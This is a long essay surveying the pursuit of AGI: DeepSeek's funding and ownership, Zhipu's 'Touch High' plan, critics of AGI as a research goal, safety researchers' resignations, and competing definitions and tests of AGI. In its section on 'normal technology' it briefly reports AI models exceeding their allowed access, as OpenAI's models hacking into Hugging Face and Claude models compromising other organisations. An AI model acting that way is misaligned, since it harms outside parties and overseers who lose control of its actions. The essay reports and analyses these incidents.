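DeepSeek also has few written commitments that outsiders could hold it to. Liang told investors that the company has a shared vision instead of formal targets. He described the vision as great goodwill towards the world, and said that nobody has written it down and each employee may understand it differently. OpenAI's charter did not stop the company from changing its emphasis, but anyone could compare the charter with Altman's later principles and see what the principles left out, which isn't possible for DeepSeek.

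### Who paid for it

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026. It raised just over 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion, which valued the company at about 400 billion yuan. Liang was the largest investor. Kong and Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics and business that translated a Chinese report on the deal, give these sums:

| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 |
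| Tencent, an internet company | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 |
| NetEase and JD.com, internet companies | 3 each |
| IDG Capital and Monolith, investment firms | 3 each |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund | 1 |

In May, TMTPost expected the Big Fund, the state's main chip investment fund, to be a lead investor alongside Alibaba and Tencent. Jiang and Chen reported that the fund did not lead the round, and Alibaba, which develops competing models, is not among the investors that Kong and Sinocism name. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek carefully chose investors whose interests matched its own and who were least hostile to it, since not everyone wanted it to succeed.

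Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", but the state AI fund contributed about 2% of the first round. The remark is easier to reconcile with an investment than with a subsidy. Even so, ChinaTalk advises against taking it literally, because the Communist Party has far more power over a small company than the company has over the party. The party can influence DeepSeek without owning shares, so the state fund's small stake is little evidence of how independent the company is.

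Liang wanted the money mainly for computing power, which he regards as the main difference between Chinese and American developers. He said he would gladly spend all of it on chips within six months if he could find enough at a reasonable price. He also wanted the money to help keep his staff, who were expected to work on AGI for its own sake. He called his team's stability DeepSeek's one core interest and losing people its greatest risk, and said the round had reduced that risk considerably because employees' share options were now worth a lot.

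DeepSeek began its next funding round within weeks, seeking at least 10 billion yuan. It was about to sign agreements when the transcript leaked in July, although the meeting's host had asked investors not to share recordings or pass on sensitive figures. DeepSeek told prospective investors that the deal was on hold. ChinaTalk reported that Liang was furious and also delayed plans for a stock market listing.

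The pause had ended by October, when The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reported that DeepSeek had raised about 100 billion yuan, after lifting its target from 50 billion to 80 billion. CATL and Tencent were again among the largest investors. Kong adds the carmaker Geely, and Kommersant's *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* reports that about 30 investors took part, including a unit of state-owned telephone company China Mobile. DeepSeek had raised more than 150 billion yuan in half a year, far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have each raised more than $100 billion.

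Liang's stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). He still owns just over two-thirds of the company, the majority that Chinese law requires for major decisions such as changing a company's articles. If his votes match his shares, the new investors can neither force DeepSeek to put revenue first nor stop him from abandoning AGI or closing the models. His May promise therefore depends on him more than on any contract or governance structure, whereas Anthropic has a trust that can choose a majority of its board.

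A listing would bring in shareholders who were not at the meeting. Kong reports that DeepSeek has been preparing since late August to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, and plans to apply at the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027. It has also hired a chief financial officer from the investment industry. The timing is uncertain. AI shares fell sharply after Anthropic's record share sale in November, and Chinese regulators have reportedly told banks informally to pause new listings, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

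### Zhipu's "Touch High" plan

Zhipu, which also uses the name Z.ai and makes the GLM models, already had public shareholders when it made a similar promise. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. On 11 July its founder, Tang Jie, told employees in an internal letter that the company would concentrate on AGI research instead of short-term commercialisation. He called this the "Touch High" plan and wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The letter set out four lines of work:

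- **Long-horizon tasks.** AI should move from answering questions at once to managing large, complicated engineering projects.
- **Autonomous agent systems.** Groups of "digital employees" should debate, cooperate, check one another's code and allocate resources.
- **Full self-training.** AI systems should create new knowledge by playing against or working with each other, with less need for human examples.
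- **Extreme safety governance.** Safety constraints should become stronger as the models become more capable.

The first three lines resemble the plans of OpenAI and DeepSeek. The fourth sets Zhipu apart from DeepSeek, at least in its stated plans. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) adds that the letter named mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions internally, as a major direction for safety research. That choice makes sense for a company that wants its models to train themselves, since people will have less direct control over what such models learn.

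Still, Tang was describing priorities, and the published accounts of the letter do not give a safety budget, a capability threshold at which Zhipu would stop, or a way for outsiders to check its progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does state thresholds. The letter is evidence that Zhipu thinks safety belongs in an AGI plan, but weaker evidence of how much Zhipu will do about it.

Tang announced the plan in July, a month after Zhipu's shares peaked, having risen by about 2,000% in less than six months. It was easy for the company to be patient then. By late November the shares had lost more than 85% of their peak value. Shareholders may now press for revenue, and unlike Liang's early investors, they bought without hearing that AGI research would come before revenue. Zhipu's response will be better evidence of its commitment than the letter.

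### Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot

The clearest statement about AGI at Tencent comes from Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now its chief AI scientist. He said at a company event in Beijing that his "personal goal" was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. He thought this would take basic research, product development and exploration at the frontier. He also suggested that China's advantage might lie in smaller, more efficient models that handle everyday tasks reliably. That sounds more like an internet company's business plan than a route to AGI, but Tencent can pursue both because it is also the largest outside investor in DeepSeek's first round.

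Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's primary objective, and that September he described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He expected AI to act autonomously and then to improve itself before reaching that point. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and also runs one of China's largest cloud computing businesses, so it can earn money from the demand for computing power even if customers prefer other companies' models. AGI and profit therefore conflict less for Alibaba than for DeepSeek, and Alibaba has not asked investors to wait for one before the other.

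Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is closer to DeepSeek in origin. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023 to reach AGI through large general-purpose models. His early milestones were handling very long texts, a world model that works with several kinds of data, and a system that could keep improving without human input. Liang considers world models irrelevant for now, so the two founders share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Both release open-weight models. Like Liang, Yang will soon have to explain his goal to public shareholders. Moonshot has closed its last private funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and hopes to raise up to $5 billion by listing in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

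## The case against AGI as a goal

Developers in the United States and China disagree about how to reach AGI, but they all think it is worth reaching. Their critics are much more divided. Some consider AGI a bad target for research, some think its arrival would change little, some think companies use the idea to attract money and influence, and some think it is too dangerous to build yet.

### A poor target for research

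In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) address researchers rather than companies. They identify six "traps" that lead researchers to choose bad goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. Two of the sixteen co-authors worked at Google and two at Hugging Face.

People use "AGI" so often that they create an illusion of consensus about the goal, although they may have quite different machines in mind. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, would drop the term for a similar reason, and suggests that speakers name the specific milestone they expect to change things, such as fully automated AI research.

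A vague goal also encourages bad science, because no experiment can show that researchers have failed to move towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AI researchers already tend to build something, find that it scores well, and then present the result as if they had tested a hypothesis. If the hypothesis concerns AGI, readers can't tell what the experiment confirmed.

Researchers may also present a political choice as a technical one. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, which gives human needs no weight. Legg and Hutter had mathematical reasons for this, but they still had to decide what should count as intelligence.

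Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a "goal lottery", in which a goal is adopted because of luck or money instead of merit. Their examples include OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work and the habit of chasing the top score on popular tests. They point out that researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of today's AI, for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which follow rules that people write by hand. The field could be making the same mistake now by putting most of its computing power into one approach.

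The term "generality debt" is modeled on technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts. A developer who promises that a system will do everything can put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but nobody can list those conditions for a system meant for every task.

The last trap is exclusion. Few people can afford the compute for AGI research, so few choose its goals, and researchers who hope to replace experts in medicine or law often don't consult them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this exclusion makes products worse as well as unfair. Image-recognition software from large companies labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and the problem persisted more than eight years later.

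"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends pursuing many specific goals at once and having a wider group of people choose them. It considers the objection that researchers only need a better account of AGI, and concedes that Google DeepMind's grid of AGI levels avoids some of the traps the paper describes. It still rejects AGI as a goal because people usually adopt it to unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the term is now so hyped that careful definitions can't fix the problem.

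The argument about hype is the better of the two, since the other assumes that the field should have many goals. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings", but this is at least as vague as AGI and close to OpenAI's stated mission. AGI's defenders can also point out that pursuing AGI is compatible in practice with pursuing specific goals. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, a specific tool with an obvious scientific use, while it was pursuing AGI. It is less certain that smaller laboratories can do the same with the compute left over.

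### Specialists that learn quickly

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also argues that researchers should give up on AGI, but it proposes another single goal in its place, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". The paper defines this as the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. It would measure this ability by how fast a system picks up new skills. One of the four co-authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

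Some critics of AGI as a goal first argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet an ordinary computer program beats him easily, and no human can navigate by echoes as a bat does. On this view, people feel their intelligence is general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do.

When LeCun made this argument in December 2025, Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis thinks a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough. Both claims can be true, and neither has much bearing on whether to build AGI, since a machine with human breadth would be extremely useful even if "general" is the wrong word for it.

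Their case for specialisation matters more. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats every other on average across all possible problems. They add that training a model on one task can make it worse at another, and that AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. A system that also had to learn an unrelated task, such as folding laundry, would probably predict protein structures less well.

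The theorem is too weak to support their argument because it averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern at all. The problems people care about have a great deal in common, so one method can do well on very many of them. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the argument, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models solved open problems without being built only for mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues note that many large models send each query to a specialised part of themselves. If so, specialisation is a reason to design general models with specialised parts, not to stop building them.

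They also doubt that language models are the right route. LeCun has argued that if a model makes an error with probability e at each token, its chance of producing n correct tokens in a row is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, the chance that its answer is still correct is about 37% after 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. But this assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Models that check their work can correct some of their mistakes. OpenAI's agents now finish some tasks that take a person most of a working day, which would be nearly impossible if any error made the whole task fail.

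Goldfeder and colleagues criticise other definitions for being hard to assess, but nobody could say when a system had met their proposed goal, because they leave open which tasks count as useful. The goal is also more ambitious than Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, since a system must be able to surpass people at everything they do. Adopting it would change how developers pursue and measure progress more than how much they aim to achieve. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would probably dislike it for another reason, as they are sceptical even of François Chollet's tests of adaptability, which they fear will become one more score to chase.

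### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will be very important but reject the idea that AGI would mark a break in history. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal.

*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter a month later, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Everybody could see that the bomb worked, and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to have no clear threshold and no immediate impact, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

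*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on how earlier technologies spread. Narayanan, in slides of the same title, divides the process into stages. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Early adopters then make simple apps with the product, and eventually society adapts, perhaps with software tailored to each person. Each stage after the invention needs training, reorganisation, new habits and sometimes new laws. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to go through these stages, and even in the industrial revolution annual growth averaged less than 3%.

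Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to danger by distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to affect. They think Dario Amodei's definition of powerful AI mixes the two. Proving a theorem is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments require somebody to grant access. However capable AI becomes, people can keep it a supervised tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want that supervision.

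OpenAI told reporters in early September 2026 that its latest model was AGI, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. The economy did not change that month, which lends a little support to the view that AI will transform it gradually. Productivity data also fit this view. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, close to the average since the 1940s. This figure counts against the expectation that better models would transform the economy at once. It is weak evidence about the next few years, because it is consistent with both a slow transformation and a sudden one that has not started yet.

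The mathematical proofs of 2026 show how much capability has grown, but they don't refute the theory. Mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks, since a computer can check a proof and nobody has to reorganise a company to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that a shortage of new findings is not what holds science back. Software is a harder test for the theory, because programmers adopted AI quickly. At OpenAI, agents overtook people in research effort within one summer, which doesn't look like a process that takes decades. But Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains in their own productivity than METR found in the company's models, which suggests that bottlenecks matter even where adoption is fastest.

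Narayanan and Kapoor have kept updating their case. In June 2026 they argued that coding agents have not replaced software engineers and won't, and in August they used two case studies to argue that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research (both essays are listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*). The historian of technology Lee Vinsel likewise thinks people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

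Recent events give less support to their distinction between capability and power. Nobody had given OpenAI's models the access they used to hack into Hugging Face in July. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), three Claude models compromised three other organisations after a configuration error connected them to the internet. Better security might have prevented both incidents, so people still had some control over how much power the models had. But hacking is a capability that a model can use to gain power, and withholding power gets harder as that capability improves.

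### Promises that attract money and influence

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a researcher at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, is more interested in what talk about AGI achieves than in whether AGI is possible. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so attention and investment can continue for years.

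He finds nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Vagueness helps a company raise money, because investors hoping for new medicines and investors hoping for cheaper labour can back the same promise. A company developing insulin can't appeal to such different hopes, because everyone knows what insulin is supposed to do.

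Venture capital suits promises of this kind. Its funds invest in unprofitable companies in the hope of exponential growth, and Belsunces Gonçalves says they encourage founders to promise too much. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion explicitly to fund AGI research, in what was then the largest private funding round in the history of technology.

He thinks the promise of AGI persuades governments by creating urgency. If AGI resembles nuclear weapons and China is racing to build it, its developers become strategic assets and regulation looks like a way to lose the race. He cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump endorsed. He also counts warnings of extinction as part of the hype, because they make company leaders look like responsible guardians and draw attention away from present harms such as job losses and energy use.

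Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this influence in six hearings of a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that industry witnesses described AI as hugely beneficial, inevitable and bound up with American values, and that senators repeated all three ideas. Senators also tended to drop the caveats. Sam Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but couldn't yet. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said he did not expect a pause in development, although he knew experts had called for one.

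These hearings are better evidence that senators and companies shared ideas than that the senators got them from the companies. Leach quotes both an Nvidia executive and a senator using the image of the AI genie being out of the bottle, but the senator used it first, two hearings earlier. The most extravagant promise came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed the 2023 call for a pause. He valued successful AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the US stock market.

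Belsunces Gonçalves's theory is also hard to disprove, because it can accommodate anything a company leader says about AGI. On his account, saying AGI is near creates urgency, saying it is far away avoids accountability, and calling it dangerous gains authority. His history is selective as well. He traces the idea to Ben Goertzel and his dislike of government, but the term first appeared in Mark Gubrud's plea for arms control. A company can also gain from a prediction that turns out to be true. In 2025 Belsunces Gonçalves called AGI almost entirely speculative, which is harder to maintain after AI's results in 2026. The companies' spending is better evidence of their sincerity than their statements.

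Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has responded to the accusation that large companies ask for regulation to keep out smaller competitors. He said a voluntary slowdown would cost those companies enormous sums, according to the Bulgarian news report *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив* in Стандарт. That is a fair point about an actual slowdown, but a company could still benefit from merely calling for one.

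### Calls to stop building it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio signed both statements. The ban would be stricter than OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 because it would not leave the decision to developers, who under OpenAI's proposal could pass each limit by showing that their safeguards were sufficient.

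On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere. But according to Reporter.gr, he had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government action or an industry-wide slowdown. He feared that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

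Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote the next day that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he thought was trying its best.

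Hubinger and Coxon thus agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Someone who stays can work on the problem with the strongest models, which Anthropic considers essential, while someone who leaves stops helping to create it. Joe Benton took a middle position, leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August to evaluate the companies from outside, at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

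In his open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time.

The obvious objection to Bengio's advice is that if only the most worried researchers leave, the least worried will build the next model. The advice would do more good if enough people followed it to slow the companies down. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, and Liang Wenfeng considers losing them DeepSeek's greatest risk. Those who leave also need somewhere to go. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing a system to watch AI agents and flag dangerous actions. Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian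 dollars in September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*.

Bengio also wants treaties similar to those on nuclear weapons. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Trump had dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes" nine days earlier. Most developers reply that if they stopped alone, someone less careful would take the lead. Coxon rejects that reasoning because, if every company accepts it, competition determines how fast the technology is developed and nobody decides whether it should exist.

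### Where the critics contradict one another

These critics can't all be right. Bengio and Coxon want to stop AI development because they expect systems powerful enough to escape human control, perhaps within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will have such power unless people hand it over, and they expect its effects to take decades. They also regard estimates like Hubinger's 10% as too unreliable to guide policy. Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them. But if he is right, a ban would give up useful technology to prevent an unlikely disaster.

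Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and argues that the fear itself is useful to the industry. That explains a chief executive's warning to the Senate better than it explains Coxon's resignation or Bengio's letter. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks such warnings help concentrate control in a few private hands, whereas Bengio is asking governments to take control away from companies. Some critics of AI also reject Narayanan and Kapoor's calmer language. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) objects to the label "normal".

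In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and forecasts of imminent superintelligence. But the two sides largely agree on which development would settle the matter. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, the process Coxon resigned over. Narayanan and Kapoor expect recursive self-improvement to meet bottlenecks in data, compute and ideas, whereas METR tentatively found none at Anthropic for the coming year.

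Narayanan and Kapoor want early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement, while Coxon wants companies to stop before it starts. Waiting for a warning is reasonable if self-improvement would take years to become dangerous, but if it would take months, there might not be enough time to act on one.

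## Can anyone tell when AGI has been reached?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to arrive without a clear threshold. For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement that required a clear threshold, because Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. The companies twice changed how they would decide whether AGI had been reached, then dropped every term that depended on the answer.

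### The AGI clause

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power. The obvious way to earn it was to build a product, but OpenAI thought that would change its focus, so it decided to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The word "pre-AGI" meant that the deal covered everything up to AGI but not AGI itself. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from its announcement to its end.

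OpenAI's charter defines AGI but doesn't specify how much work counts as "most" or who should check. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide that AGI had arrived, and could then end or renegotiate the rights of Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in it. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board paying investors their capped return, saying "bye" and leaving them with no legal recourse.

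OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement included a financial test for AGI, the news site The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The test protected Microsoft, whose rights could not lapse until OpenAI had such systems.

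The contract's profit threshold was a poor test of intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. The threshold was also an unclear test of profit, since deciding whether a system is "able to generate" a given amount requires a forecast. Fletcher and Khan ask whether the AI itself would have to create the new value. They add that a threshold in a contract can reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do, even if the technology doesn't change.

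Elon Musk had an incentive to argue that AGI had already been reached. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, he claimed that GPT-4 and two of its variants had achieved a form of it. If a court had agreed, Microsoft's licence might not have covered them.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that, under an agreement with Microsoft, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. The agreement also made the panel's verdict matter much less, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. The verdict would still affect OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 at the latest.

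A panel could reassure Microsoft that OpenAI would not be judging itself, but the panel still needed a definition of AGI to apply. OpenAI's announcement did not give that definition or name the panel's members. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition "remains the same", so a definition existed, but the public could not check a verdict against it.

The agreement stopped depending on AGI on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took it to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did Foley, a journalist who has long specialised in Microsoft, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026).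 The terms now depend on two dates and a sum of money, which are easier to check than whether AGI has been reached.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make the question answerable by defining AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models.

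Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on how people's results on different mental tests are related. They left out physical abilities and gave each of the other ten a weight of 10%. By their definition, a system that scores 100% is AGI.

| Ability | What testers check | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
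|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Everything from spelling to long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
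| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has weighted parts. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) 2. Planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 earned all of these points except two for induction and the one for adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person uses feedback on each attempt to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards.

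Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of setting fixed questions, and let anyone grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. They advise graders to rephrase questions, because developers sometimes train models on material very close to a known test. This flexibility makes the score harder to game, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

Adding up the points also hides weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall with nothing for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten results. The total also depends heavily on how the scores are averaged. A geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

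Nobody seems to have published an official score for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 table. It would be unwise to estimate today's figure by extrapolating from GPT-4's 27% and GPT-5's 57%, because 22 of the 43 points GPT-5 missed were in the three memory abilities, and memory storage had not improved since GPT-4.

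### Why "human-level" has no fixed reference point

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a statement such as "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, their relative importance, the scoring method and the resources allowed. Comparing the system with people doesn't supply these, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of human tasks.

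Majumdar measures a system A by its average performance. For a finite list of tasks, this is:

G(A) = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ, A, B)

The sum runs over every task τ, weighted by μ(τ), and the weights add up to 1. Π is the system's score on the task, from 0 to 1, within a budget B that limits compute, time and tools. Suppose a system scores 0.95 at proving theorems and 0.2 at running an office for three months. Its average is 0.875 if proofs make up 90% of the mix of tasks and 0.275 if they make up 10%. The same system would pass a threshold of 0.7 with the first mix and fail with the second.

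Majumdar's full definition has nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, good use of tools and realistic confidence in one's own answers. The breadth condition requires success on nearly all tasks in the mix, with a small allowance for failures. Majumdar proves that a system that fails at any task can lose its AGI status if somebody gives that task more weight. The paper describes the necessary change as arbitrarily small, but the proof requires a change larger than the allowance. If a definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, for example, changing slightly more than 5% of the mix is enough.

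Requiring a system to qualify under every possible mix of tasks would mean judging it by its worst task, since a mix could give that task all the weight. No person would pass such a test. Majumdar also concludes that no computer procedure can correctly sort every possible system into AGI and not AGI, and that an AI can't reliably certify itself. Testers can still gather strong evidence about a particular system.

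The theorems are less damaging than they sound, because every average depends on its weights. Governments measure inflation with a published basket of goods, and the result is useful even though another basket would give a different figure. Hendrycks and colleagues have likewise chosen and published weights for their AGI score, so it has a definite meaning, but other people can reasonably prefer different weights.

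### Five tests of the systems of late 2026

Different definitions of AGI have already led to opposite conclusions about the same systems. Aguilera Briones (2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*) tested the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he compared the claim with several families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Google DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability score and François Chollet's focus on learning did not, and the economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the models have improved greatly since.

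OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives it 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that it can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. Taking Astra together with the other leading models of late 2026, the five tests come out like this:

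| Test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | In October OpenAI's agents, working alone, completed 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours | No |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Models beat typical professionals at many desk tasks but do not learn a job over months | Competent AGI is arguable, higher levels are not |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Models prove hard theorems and operate computers, but need people to choose goals and check long projects | No |
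| Ten-ability score | No published total since GPT-5, and continual learning remains unsolved | Below 100% |
| $100 billion profit test | OpenAI was still planning how to become profitable in April | Not shown |

Current systems most clearly fail the definition in OpenAI's charter, because the company's agents fall short even in a field where it has worked hard to make them useful. The profit test is the least informative, since a developer could build a highly capable system and give it away.

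Google DeepMind's levels are the closest to being met because Competent AGI requires only matching the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, concluded before Astra's release that AI had not reached it. He wrote that models were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Astra's computer skills have since made part of that list out of date. The weakness in learning remains, which matters because Morris and colleagues count learning new skills as part of generality.

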